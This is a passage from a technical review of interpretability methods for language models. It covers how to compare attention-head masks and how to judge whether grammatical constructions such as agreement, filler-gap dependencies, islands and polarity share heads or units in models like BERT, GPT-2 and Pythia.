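Two masks of 10 heads that share 5 contain 15 different heads, so their Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33, although each shares half its heads with the other. Unequal sizes also lower the index. If a mask of 5 heads lies entirely inside a mask of 20, the index is only 0.25. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) therefore also divides the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 here.

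Random masks of $k_A$ and $k_B$ heads in a model with $N$ heads share $k_A k_B / N$ heads on average. For masks of 10 heads out of 144, this chance level is 0.69. Two random masks of this size share three or more heads 2.3% of the time, and five or more about once in 9,000 pairs. The formula assumes that a search is equally likely to select any head. If both searches select heads only from the same four layers of GPT-2 small, the effective $N$ is 48 and the chance level rises to 2.1. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of flattery and lying, always selects about $\sqrt{N}$ heads, so that two random sets share about one.

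### The repeat-search ceiling

Suppose the masks for two kinds of agreement share 5 of their 10 heads. On its own, this number suggests two half-separate mechanisms. But if two searches on the same structure share only 6 heads, because of the instability described earlier, 6 is the most that two different structures could be expected to share. Subtracting the chance level from both numbers gives

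$$\frac{5 - 0.69}{6 - 0.69} \approx 0.81$$

so the two structures reach about 81% of the attainable maximum.

Some structures give more repeatable results than others, so each needs its own ceiling. Let $p_h$ be the probability that a search on structure A selects head $h$, and $q_h$ the same probability for structure B. Two independent searches on A share $\sum_h p_h^2$ heads on average, while a search on A and a search on B share $\sum_h p_h q_h$. The corrected measure is then

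$$r = \frac{\sum_h p_h q_h - k_A k_B/N}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_h p_h^2 - k_A^2/N\right)\left(\sum_h q_h^2 - k_B^2/N\right)}}$$

This is the ordinary correlation between $p_h$ and $q_h$ across heads. It equals 1 if every head is as likely to be selected for one structure as for the other, even if the individual searches are unstable. But the estimate depends heavily on the ceiling. If the repeated searches shared 7 heads instead of 6, the result in the example would fall from 0.81 to 0.68, so two or three repeats are too few to estimate the ceiling.

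Repeated searches for the same structure should vary everything that varies between the searches for the two structures, except the structure itself. *Induction Meets Biology* drew new data for each of its five seeds before comparing tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared searches on two halves of one task's data and found that their results overlapped at least as much as those of searches on different tasks.

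Varying only the seed can set the ceiling on overlap too high. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank got identical masks from five seeds on one string operation, but when they replaced switched-off activations with zeros instead of means, the new mask had a Jaccard index of only 0.54 with the old one. The search method can matter even more. Li and Subramani found an average index of 0.23 between two methods on the same task, but 0.56 between two tasks with the same method. Masks for two structures are therefore comparable only if they were found with the same method and replacement values.

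Changing the sentences can also lower the overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlap indices between 0.30 and 0.66 for searches on variants of one task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. A ceiling from a single BLiMP template is therefore probably too high for two structures that use different templates, and would make them look more separate than they are.

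### Comparing scores instead of selected heads

A ten-head mask includes the head ranked tenth and excludes the one ranked eleventh, even if their scores are almost equal. Correlating the importance scores of all heads avoids this cut-off. An ordinary correlation can be high because of a single head with an extreme score, such as a bottom-layer head that is necessary for every task. A rank correlation prevents that, but it gives the order of a hundred nearly useless heads as much weight as the order of the important ones. Noise in the scores lowers both correlations, so they need a repeat-search ceiling too.

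Researchers can also cluster many structures by the similarity of their scores. Clustering algorithms find groups even in random numbers, so defining the groups in advance and testing them is safer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with sets of neurons. It subtracts the mean overlap between domains from the mean overlap within them, then repeats the calculation 10,000 times with shuffled domain labels. This test needs enough structures. There are only ten ways to split six structures into two groups of three, so shuffling the labels would reproduce even a perfect grouping one time in ten.

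### Testing one structure's mask on another

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the mask for structure B handles structure A. With $S_A$ as the score on A's sentences, it is

$$F(A \leftarrow B) = \frac{S_A(K_B) - S_A(\varnothing)}{S_A(F) - S_A(\varnothing)}$$

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) applies a version of this to connections between components. Only the list of connections is transferred, while the sentences and the replacement values come from task A. For sets of a fixed size, the paper divides the result by $F(A \leftarrow A)$, the faithfulness of A's own set, because even that set may not reproduce the full model's score.

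If A's own mask scores 0.90 and B's mask scores 0.72, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio is also 0.8 if they score 0.10 and 0.08, even though neither mask works. Kisako and colleagues warn that small denominators can inflate the ratio in this way, so the raw scores should always accompany it.

Transfer may also work in only one direction, because B's mask may keep every head A needs while A's mask lacks some that B needs. Larger masks tend to transfer better simply because they keep more of the model, so the baseline should be a random mask of the same size as B's.

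### Removing one structure's heads

The opposite test removes B's heads from the full model and measures the damage to A. Li and Subramani summarise such tests with a specificity gap. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task A loses when they remove task B's components, and there are $T$ tasks, the gap for A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that A depends no more on its own components than on those of other tasks. On six tasks that did not test grammar, sets of heads and MLP blocks had an average gap of 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. The sets shared many components, mostly MLP blocks. Li and Subramani examined the few heads that the sets for one model shared and found that they had general-purpose roles.

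If two structures share heads, removing the heads for one will also lower the model's score on the other. The same drop could occur if those heads matter for many tasks, so an unrelated task has to serve as a control. Suppose removing the heads for subject-verb agreement lowers the score on that structure by 40 points and the score on determiner-noun agreement by 35. If the score on recalling capital cities falls by only 5 points, the two kinds of agreement depend on heads that matter little for recalling capitals. If that score also falls by 35 points, the result is not evidence about grammar.

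Li and Subramani also divide the components identified for two tasks into those that both tasks share and those found for only one, then remove each group separately. This shows whether the shared components matter to the tasks or were merely identified for both.

### When overlap and transfer disagree

Even a large overlap does not guarantee that a set works. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared automatically selected sets with the set of components that earlier researchers had identified by hand for the name-completion task. The smallest automatic set that contained at least 90% of those components had a faithfulness of 0%. Overlap and transfer can come apart for several reasons:

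| Cause | Overlap | Transfer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two redundant heads can do the same job for both structures | low | high | repeat the search on each structure |
| Both structures need heads that every task needs | high | varies | compare with an unrelated task |
| B's mask lacks one head that A cannot do without | high | low | add A's missing heads to B's mask |

The earlier example of a ten-step mechanism with two interchangeable heads per step illustrates the first row. If two structures both use this mechanism, their masks overlap no more than the masks from two searches on one structure do, yet the model handles both structures perfectly with either mask. The corrected sharing is therefore 1. Removing one mask's ten heads would damage neither structure, because the other ten remain. To test whether the structures depend on the same heads, a researcher must remove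 every head that any of the repeated searches selected.

General-purpose heads are harder to detect because they can still add to the overlap after the chance and repeat-search corrections. If each agreement mask also shares 5 heads with the mask for capital cities, the corrected value of 0.81 is not evidence of a grammar module.

### Separate weights for the same sum

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use separate weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when one function is needed in two places. They trained small networks on arithmetic, froze them, and used Gumbel-sigmoid gates to learn a mask over individual weights for each part of the task. They then inverted each mask to remove the weights that part needs and keep the rest.

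One network had to add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output units for both operations. Another had to add two separate pairs of numbers, with separate input and output units for each pair. All sums and products were modulo 100, so guessing is right 1% of the time. The table gives accuracies for simple feedforward networks after the removal.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first part (%) | Accuracy on second part (%) |
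|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | for addition | 13 | 69 |
| Addition, multiplication | for multiplication | 20 | 17 |
| First sum, second sum | for the first sum | 20 | 94 |
| First sum, second sum | for the second sum | 92 | 21 |

The two identical sums were easy to separate, but the two different operations were not. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where a function gets its inputs and sends its outputs than on what it computes. Multiplication also used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which helps explain why removing its weights damaged both operations so much.

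They also checked that their masks could detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, which made the two sums indistinguishable in the layers in between, and the masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers. To measure repeatability, they trained pairs of masks on image classifiers and found an average Jaccard index of 93%. They prefer to draw conclusions from losses in performance because nobody knows how much sharing to expect in most tasks.

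Two grammatical structures might therefore share heads because their test sentences have the same format, or use different heads for the same computation. The second problem is less likely in a transformer because a head applies the same weights at every word position. But Csordás and colleagues point out that a transformer can only reuse a component this way within one layer. If one structure needs a step early in the network and another needs it late, the model has to learn the step twice.

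### The parts of an agreement rule

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a network handles the parts of a rule separately. For their language experiments, they trained BERT-Small, which has four layers, to find the odd one out among four sentences. For singular agreement, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, while the fourth had a mismatch, as in "the senator to the side of the parents are young".

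Solving this task requires the number of both the subject and the verb. Lepori and colleagues learned a mask over the model's weights for each, using sentences in which only that word's number identified the odd one out. They then tested the subnetwork each mask selected, and the model without that subnetwork, on cases that depended on the subject's number and cases that depended on the verb's. They did the same for reflexives, using the number of the pronoun (*himself* or *themselves*) and of its antecedent.

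All four kinds of subnetwork did better on their own part of the rule than on the other. Removing a subnetwork also tended to reduce performance more on its own part than on the other. This difference was statistically significant for subjects, pronouns and antecedents, but not for verbs.

Masks on untrained networks also produced subnetworks that handled one part better than the other. But when Lepori and colleagues removed these subnetworks, the rest of BERT-Small often still did better on the part that the subnetwork was supposed to handle. A subnetwork that is good at only one part is therefore weak evidence of a separate mechanism. Selective damage is stronger evidence, but for each trained model and part, Lepori and colleagues chose among 24 settings by how selective the damage was on validation data. They reused those settings for the untrained networks instead of searching again,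 so the comparison favours the trained models.

The experiments provide limited evidence about grammar. The subject or antecedent was always the second word, and the verb or pronoun came later, so each pair of masks may separate two positions rather than two grammatical operations. Because each model learned only one structure, the study also cannot show whether agreement and reflexives share weights.

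One of their vision models shows why each task needs its own ceiling. Three masks for whether one shape was inside another overlapped by 96% to 99%, depending on the layer, while three masks for the number of shapes overlapped by only 13% to 52%. The overlap between the two tasks was 3% to 32%, and in every layer it was lower than the overlap within either task.

### Ten operations on strings

Mondorf and colleagues compared masks for operations that clearly have parts in common. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations, then learned masks over the individual numbers that its attention and feedforward modules produce. Among the operations, *copy* returns a string unchanged, *repeat* writes it twice, and *echo* writes the last symbol once more. *Swap* exchanges the first and last symbols, *reverse* reverses the order of all the symbols, and *shift* moves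 the first symbol to the end. *Append* and *prepend* join two strings in opposite orders.

The chance values in the next table are rough, because they assume that every activation is equally likely to be in a mask.

| X | Y | Jaccard index | By chance | X's mask on Y (% correct) | Y's mask on X (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat | copy | 0.27 | 0.09 | 90 | 0 |
| echo | copy | 0.39 | 0.07 | 83 | 0 |
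| swap | reverse | 0.42 | 0.09 | 27 | 1 |
| swap | shift | 0.38 | 0.09 | 7 | 0 |
| prepend | append | 0.46 | 0.22 | 64 | 0 |

*Repeat* and *copy* have the lowest overlap in the table but the best transfer. *Swap* and *reverse* overlap much more, but neither mask works well for the other function. In every pair, transfer is also better in one direction than the other, so averaging the two directions would hide most of the result.

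The replacement values may cause part of the lopsidedness. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the *copy* mask on another operation, they fixed everything outside the mask at its average value during copying, and those averages might themselves make the model copy. On *swap*, the *copy* mask scored 0.64 for faithfulness over the whole output, but only 0.01 on the symbols that the two operations treat differently. Transfer scores should therefore cover only the places where the two tasks require different answers. With minimal pairs, the margin at the critical word mostly meets this requirement already.

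Mondorf and colleagues also combined masks by keeping everything in either one. The model solved 6% of *echo* problems with the *repeat* mask and none with the *reverse* mask, but 78% with their union. On *shift*, it solved 7% with the *swap* mask, 0% with the *reverse* mask, and 33% with their union. But accuracy on *reverse* fell from 96% with its own mask to 10% with the *repeat*–*reverse* union.

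They take the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. However, the *repeat*–*reverse* union keeps roughly twice as many activations as *echo*'s own mask, and the full model can do *echo* almost perfectly, so adding back any parts of the model might help. Adding a random set of the same size to the *repeat* mask would test this. The same design could test whether grammatical structures share heads, by checking whether the union of two structures' masks handles a third structure better than the union of one mask with random heads.

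## Whether related constructions share heads

The broadest search for shared heads is *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024). It scored every attention head in BERT and RoBERTa on all 67 BLiMP paradigms, then grouped the paradigms with similar scores. Later studies, which look at fewer constructions in more detail or at other parts of the network, only partly support these groups.

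### A value for every head

The score comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's reward among its players. Suppose we switch on a model's $N$ heads one at a time in some order $\pi$, and let $P_h^\pi$ be the heads that are already on when head $h$ has its turn. The Shapley head value is the average gain from switching on $h$, over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ V\big(P_h^\pi \cup \{h\}\big) - V\big(P_h^\pi\big) \Big]$$

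$V(K)$ is the model's accuracy with only the heads in $K$ on. For the earlier four-head example, we can calculate Shapley values using the margin instead of accuracy. Head A adds 2 if B is off and nothing if B is on. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A's value is 1. B also gets 1, the harmful head C gets −1, and D gets 0. One-shot ranking gave A and B a score of zero, so Shapley values are a clear improvement when heads can replace each other.

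An exact calculation for 144 heads would need the accuracy of all $2^{144}$ masks. Fekete and Bjerva use three shortcuts from earlier work on pruning. They sample random orders, they take measurements only while at least half of the heads are on, and they stop sampling a head once the sign of its value is clear. For this last decision they use the bound

$$|\hat\varphi_h - \varphi_h| \;\le\; \frac{3L}{t} + \sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2L}{t}}, \qquad L = \ln 30 \approx 3.4$$

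where $\hat\varphi_h$ is the average of $t$ measurements and $\sigma_t$ is their standard deviation. The constants assume that the measurements span a range of 1 and allow an error probability of 10%. Sampling ends when the right-hand side is smaller than $|\hat\varphi_h|$, which makes the sign correct with a probability of 90%.

The shortcuts change what the values mean. With at least half of the heads on, B is already off in only about a quarter of the measurements of A (in a large model), so A's average gain is about 0.5 instead of 1. Heads E and F, which are useful only together, would get about 1.5 each instead of 1. The truncated values are therefore still biased towards heads without a back-up, though less than one-shot ranking is. The stopping rule also determines only whether a head's value is positive or negative. If sampling stops as soon as the rule allows, the true value could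 be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate. This is enough to decide which heads help, but the clustering depends on how large the values are.

### Ten clusters of paradigms

BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks and do not assign a probability to a sentence the way GPT-2 does, so Fekete and Bjerva trained a classifier on top of each to decide which of two sentences from the same paradigm is grammatical. The two sentences usually come from different minimal pairs, so the classifier can't just compare the one word that differs. Training left the models' original weights frozen and changed only small added matrices called low-rank adapters (LoRA). Fekete and Bjerva used 800 pairs from each paradigm for training and another 100 per paradigm to calculate the head values.

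Each paradigm then has a list of 144 values. Fekete and Bjerva sorted these lists into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each list to the group with the nearest average. Six groups largely match between the two models. To test the groups in BERT, they zeroed the ten heads with the highest values for one paradigm at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on every paradigm. If the paradigms in a group share heads, zeroing the top heads for one of them should lower accuracy on the group more than zeroing the top heads for a paradigm outside it. A negative $t$ in the table indicates this result.

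| Cluster | Typical contents | $t$ | Adjusted $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Gina explains Alan fires himself | −8.7 | < 0.001 |
| Filler-gap | questions with a gap; fronted reflexives | −4.9 | < 0.001 |
| Polarity | Only Bill would ever complain | −4.8 | < 0.001 |
| Quantifiers | No girl attacked fewer than two waiters | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| *Wh* vs *that* | gaps that lack a question word | −1.9 | 0.16 |
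| Islands | Whose museums had Dana alarmed? | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Three of the six differences are significant. When Fekete and Bjerva repeated the test on 125 random clusters, only two gave a significant result. The quantifier and *wh*/*that* clusters each contain only two paradigms in BERT, which leaves four measurements inside the cluster, so these tests had little chance of reaching significance. The island cluster has five paradigms, but masks from inside it did no more damage than masks from outside.

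The pruning test is partly circular, however. K-means groups paradigms with similar head values, so their top-ten masks will tend to contain the same heads. A cluster of two paradigms also yields four measurements, so the within-cluster results must include pruning each paradigm with its own mask. The random clusters presumably included these measurements too, so they alone don't explain the three significant results. But the paradigms in random clusters weren't grouped by similar head values. The test therefore confirms that head values predict damage from pruning, but the evidence for shared grammar has to come from which paradigms were clustered together.

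Some of the evidence that related constructions share heads is fairly good. In both models, six of the seven polarity paradigms fell into one cluster, and the filler-gap paradigms that test a gap without a question word formed a cluster of their own. This split among the filler-gap paradigms matches a difference in accuracy that Warstadt and colleagues found in GPT-2, which did much worse on gaps without a question word than on question words without a gap.

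The grouping in BERT is less convincing. One of its clusters holds 25 paradigms from nine of BLiMP's categories, including all eight for determiner-noun agreement and five for argument structure. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that RoBERTa, which has no such cluster, distinguishes constructions better because it was trained on ten times as much text. The 25 paradigms might depend on the same heads, but k-means could also have grouped them because none of them has a distinctive set of heads.

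BERT's clusters are also unstable. Fekete and Bjerva reran k-means 100 times on the same values and scored how well the results matched the reported clusters. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score about 0.28. RoBERTa's reruns scored 0.77, but BERT's scored only 0.50. RoBERTa's clusters matched the reported BERT clusters slightly better, at 0.53. This suggests the models are similar, since they agree about as well as the instability allows, but the membership of any one BERT cluster deserves little weight.

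Two further objections concern the values themselves. First, Fekete and Bjerva zero the heads, and they acknowledge that some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. If the same few heads cause this damage in every paradigm, it will make all the lists more alike. Second, the values describe a trained classifier. Fekete and Bjerva argue that low-rank adapters only emphasise what a model already represents, but theirs were trained on 53,600 sentence pairs from the same templates as the test pairs. Every paradigm also uses the same format, in which the model compares two sentences and gives one of two labels, so heads that help with this format would matter for every paradigm even if the original model never used them for grammar.

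### Agreement

In RoBERTa, all eight determiner-noun paradigms share a cluster with three of the six subject-verb agreement paradigms. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found a similar connection in seven newer models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, without a classifier or mask search. A unit in their study is one number in the residual stream after one layer, so GPT-2 XL has 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 of them. For each unit, they compared its absolute value at the last token of 1,000 grammatical and 1,000 ungrammatical sentences. They selected the 1% of units with the largest $t$-statistic as the paradigm's set.

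Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units separately on two halves of a paradigm's sentences. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the paradigm, while random sets would share 1%. They then compared the sets for all 2,211 pairs of paradigms and found overlaps from 0.05% to 86%. No unit in any model was in the sets for all 67 paradigms. The next table gives the average overlap for the three kinds of agreement, in percent. Anaphor agreement is the match between a reflexive and the noun it refers to, as in "Many girls insulted themselves".

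| | Same kind of agreement | Other kinds of agreement | Other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject-verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

The middle column is the most interesting, because determiner-noun and subject-verb paradigms use different sentences. After correction for chance and the repeat-selection ceiling, as described earlier, a 22% overlap between different kinds of agreement is between a fifth and a third of the attainable maximum. That is far more than agreement shares with the rest of grammar, but most of the units still belong to only one kind of agreement.

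The evidence that these units matter to the model is weaker. Zeroing a paradigm's own set lowered accuracy on that paradigm by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Gemma (20.9 points) and Mistral (12.7) account for almost two thirds of the total effect, and DeepSeek lost only 0.8 points. A second version set each ablated unit to a single mean taken over all units in all layers, and the gap narrowed to 7.9 points for the paradigm's own set against 5.8 for random units. The usual mean ablation would instead give each unit its own average.

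These ablations test each set of units only on its own paradigm. Removing the subject-verb units and measuring determiner-noun agreement would show whether the shared units serve the same function in both, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues leave further causal tests of this kind to future work. The shared units might simply respond to the presence of an error. If a wrong verb and a wrong noun produce the same kind of response late in the network, the two paradigms will share units even if different heads detected the errors. In a separate search over the outputs of attention and MLP modules, most units for agreement were in MLP outputs, and those for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the final layers. Attention contributed more of the units for polarity, binding and filler-gap dependencies. Agreement therefore shows the most sharing but, by this method, the least involvement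 of attention, so a head mask might miss much of what agreement constructions share.

The pattern outside English is mixed. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemma on Russian and Chinese test sets modelled on BLiMP. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units with each other and 16% to 19% with other phenomena, so agreement stands out less than in English. In Chinese, the match between a noun and its classifier (a word that goes between a number and a noun) shared only 0.5% of its units with other kinds of agreement and 2.1% with phenomena that are not agreement. The choice of classifier depends on meaning, such as whether the noun refers to an animal or something flat. The units that English agreement paradigms share may therefore relate to grammatical number rather than to agreement in general.

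The units also overlap between languages. English agreement shares 10% of its units with Russian agreement and 2.2% with Chinese. For subject-verb agreement alone, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 1,586 pairs of languages, drawn from 57, and found that grammatically similar languages share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46). In their larger set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for Tamil and Breton.

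### Filler-gap dependencies

Swapping experiments give the best evidence for shared heads. Kumon and Yanaka tested seven constructions in which a fronted phrase fills a gap, including embedded questions, relative clauses, clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared") and topicalisation ("Actually, the kid the guest hated"). The three heads in layers 7 and 9 of Pythia-1b described earlier stood out across the constructions. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had a few prominent shared heads, but in other parts of the network.

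The three heads seem to help with more than filler-gap constructions. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by a factor between 0.8 and 2, which amounts to setting their gates $m_h$ to that factor, and tested the model on BLiMP. Factors above 1 improved accuracy on the filler-gap paradigms or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. These paradigms included subject gaps and gaps in a lower clause, although the original prompts contained only object gaps in a single clause. Accuracy also rose noticeably on islands, binding, polarity and quantifiers. On subject-verb agreement, it rose only where words with a different number come between the subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general.

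The sharing is broader than a filler-gap module would predict. A model might benefit from any increase in the information that reaches the last word, so amplifying three other heads from the same layers would show how much of the improvement depends on these particular heads. Kumon and Yanaka also amplified the corresponding heads in an instruction-tuned Gemma model by 1.5, but its accuracy on the HANS inference pairs rose only from 52.3% to 54.9%.

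Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, had already tested the same seven constructions in larger Pythia models. They swapped a single direction in the residual stream. If $b$ is the vector for "I know that the man liked" and $s$ the vector for "I know who the man liked", the swap gives

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

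where $a$ is a direction of length 1 that training adjusts until the model expects a gap. To measure sharing, they trained $a$ on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. Their score is the change in the log-odds of the two continuations, a full stop or *him*. The transfer was significantly larger than transfer to subject-verb agreement at every word position from the filler to the verb.

At the verb, including the tested construction in the training set raised the score by only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. Matching training and test sentences on whether the missing object was a person or a thing had a much larger effect. In Pythia-1.4b, the score averaged about 11.2 when they matched and 6.9 when they did not. Standard accounts of filler-gap dependencies do not make this distinction. A score of 6.9 still corresponds to a roughly thousandfold increase in the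 odds of a gap, so the mechanisms for *who* and *what* overlap heavily but are not identical.

Transfer also depended on the pair of constructions. Directions from common constructions tended to work on rare ones, but less so the other way around. Boguraev and colleagues counted 308 embedded questions but only 6 pseudo-clefts (such as "Who the man liked was …") in 16,622 sentences of web text, and suggest that the model reuses mechanisms it develops for frequent constructions to handle rare ones. Relative clauses were an exception. They were the most common construction, with 504 cases, but transferred poorly, perhaps because they attach to a noun while most of the others do not. Kumon and Yanaka's findings about training fit the idea of reuse. Swaps in the residual stream reached nearly their final effect for embedded questions by step 4,000, but their effect for pseudo-clefts was still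 growing after step 10,000.

Kumon and Yanaka point out that the residual stream can't show which heads are responsible, because different heads can write the same information. Their head-level result answers this criticism for single clauses. The situation is less clear for sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues applied directions from single-clause sentences to these. The directions worked up to *nurse*, where the two kinds of sentence are still identical, lost most of their effect from *said* to the second *the*, and partly recovered at *liked*. The researchers conclude that the model handles main and embedded clauses with different mechanisms.

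A less drastic explanation of the result is that a direction for placing a gap may not work while the model is still holding the filler, even if the same heads eventually move *who* to the right place. At *said*, the model has to keep *who* for later, whereas at the verb of a single-clause sentence it can place the gap immediately. Performance on BLiMP's long-distance paradigms also improved when Kumon and Yanaka amplified their three heads, which suggests that the two constructions share some of the mechanism.

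### Islands

A sentence like "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong because a question word cannot normally come out of one half of a phrase joined by *and*. Yet "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) asked whether models process the bad sentences with a separate mechanism or with a weakened form of the ordinary filler-gap mechanism. They made templates from 33 such phrases that people had rated on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 25 models, these ratings correlated at 0.54 to 0.80 with how strongly a model linked the question word to a gap.

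Boguraev and Mahowald then trained directions in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b on plain questions such as "I saw what she got", and swapped those directions in the sentences with *and*. The swap had a larger effect in sentences where the model more strongly predicted a gap. They conclude that the models use the ordinary mechanism in all these sentences but block it to varying degrees.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures are closely related. Let $M(x)$ be the log-odds of continuing sentence $x$ with an object over ending it, and let $b$ and $s$ be the versions with *that* and *what*. The strength of the link and the effect of the swap are

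$$\text{link} = M(b) - M(s), \qquad \text{effect} = M(b) - M(b_{\text{swap}})$$

A swap that transferred everything would make $M(b_{\text{swap}})$ equal to $M(s)$, and the two measures would be identical. If a model hardly distinguishes *what* from *that* after "hates art and loves", even a complete swap can have very little effect, so small effects in islands would occur whether or not the mechanism is shared. Directions from plain questions work on acceptable sentences such as "looked down and saw", which is stronger evidence about whether the mechanism is shared because they could have failed there.

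Boguraev and Mahowald also looked for the block itself. They used six acceptable and six unacceptable phrases to train directions that make a model treat an unacceptable phrase like an acceptable one. The directions also worked on phrases outside the training set, and a phrase's position along them reflected how strongly the model expected a gap. After projecting unrelated text onto these directions, they hypothesized that models represent *and* differently when it links related events than when it only adds one thing to another.

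If islands are blocked gaps, the heads for islands and for filler-gap dependencies should overlap. In support of this, performance on islands improved when Kumon and Yanaka amplified the filler-gap heads. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found almost no overlap between islands and other phenomena, but their method could not have detected a shared gap mechanism. Both sentences in an island pair, such as "Whose museums had Dana alarmed?" and "Whose had Dana alarmed museums?", contain a question word and a gap. Comparing them cancels out the mechanism they share and leaves only the units that respond to the violation. Those units differ between kinds of island, overlapping by 4.9% on average. The most plausible reading is that many different conditions can block a common gap mechanism, and that there is no single set of island heads.

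### Polarity, binding and the comparison as a whole

The table sets the results side by side. The unit overlaps are averages within the category and, after the slash, with all other categories.

| Phenomenon | Head values (Fekete and Bjerva) | Unit overlap, % (Kryvosheieva and colleagues) | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | determiner-noun together, subject-verb divided | 69/10, 40/9 and 23/8 | no direct test of sharing between kinds |
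| Filler-gap | two clusters; the larger passes the pruning test | 13/5 | three shared heads; good transfer within a clause |
| Islands | one cluster; fails the pruning test | 5/2 | ordinary gap mechanism, blocked by degrees |
| Polarity | one cluster; passes | 7/3 | different heads for different licensors |
| Binding | a cluster of its own, but some paradigms join filler-gap; passes | 7/5 | not tested |

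The studies agree most on filler-gap dependencies, although the unit overlap is modest, and disagree most clearly on polarity. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight settings that allow the polarity items *any* or *ever*, including negation ("No patient"), conditionals and superlatives. In their swaps, the important heads depended on the setting. With "No patient", the information moved to the last word in earlier layers than with some of the other settings. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that each setting combines syntax and meaning in its own way. In BERT, however, the heads for one polarity paradigm also mattered for the others.

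The word *ever* may explain the difference. All seven polarity paradigms in BLiMP use it, and a classifier judging these sentences needs heads that find it and relate it to the rest of the sentence. Kumon and Yanaka kept the polarity item the same and changed only the word that licenses it, so they measured the processing that comes before *ever*. Both results can hold if a model shares heads for processing *ever* but not for detecting what licenses it.

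The conflicting results for binding may come from averaging over paradigms that the models process differently. Binding paradigms share only slightly more units with each other (6.5%) than with other phenomena (5.2%). But in both models' head values, two of the seven binding paradigms fall in the filler-gap cluster. One of these uses sentences like "It's himself that this cashier attacked", where the reflexive has moved to the front. If these two work differently from the other five, 10 of the 21 pairs in the binding average combine paradigms of different kinds. BLiMP took its categories from linguistic theory, so low overlap within a category can also mean that the model groups the paradigms differently.

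### Shared words and templates

Paradigms might share heads simply because their sentences look alike. Shared nouns, names and verbs can't fully explain the overlaps, which range from almost nothing to 86% even though all of BLiMP's paradigms draw on one word list. Shared function words and sentence patterns are more plausible causes. All eight determiner-noun paradigms contain *this*, *that*, *these* or *those*, and several differ only by an added adjective, so their 69% overlap may come largely from near-identical sentences. The 86% pair is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because one paradigm creates the error by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner.

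Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran two controls on such effects. In one, they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random and selected units as before. The units selected from two halves of the data then overlapped by 1.03%, which is chance level. This rules out the possibility that some units are selected every time because their values vary widely. But random labels also remove any consistent difference in wording between the two groups, so the control can't rule out units that respond to a particular word or pattern.

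The other control replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with one of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar. Units that respond to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement (15% to 23%). But it is about twice the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar (6% to 8%). Much of what the agreement paradigms share may therefore be a response to an unexpected word. The units for subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies overlapped more than chance with units selected on other test sets, some built from natural sentences, so they are not purely a product of BLiMP's templates.

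Fekete and Bjerva mixed up the minimal pairs so that their classifier could not rely on surface features alone, but its training and test sentences came from the same templates and vocabulary, so their clusters are the most exposed to this objection. Testing on new templates that share no words with the training set would show whether the same paradigms still group together.

The filler-gap results are the best controlled. Boguraev and colleagues included a control with the same two continuations but no gap. The model should expect *him* after "some boy liked" and a full stop after "some man ran". Directions from filler-gap sentences had little effect on these control sentences, so they do more than make a full stop likely. The weaker transfer between *who* and *what* shows that the specific words still matter somewhat. In their study of islands, Boguraev and Mahowald trained a second direction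 at every site on the same sentences with the labels reversed, and subtracted its effect to remove whatever a flexible method can achieve by learning arbitrary labels.

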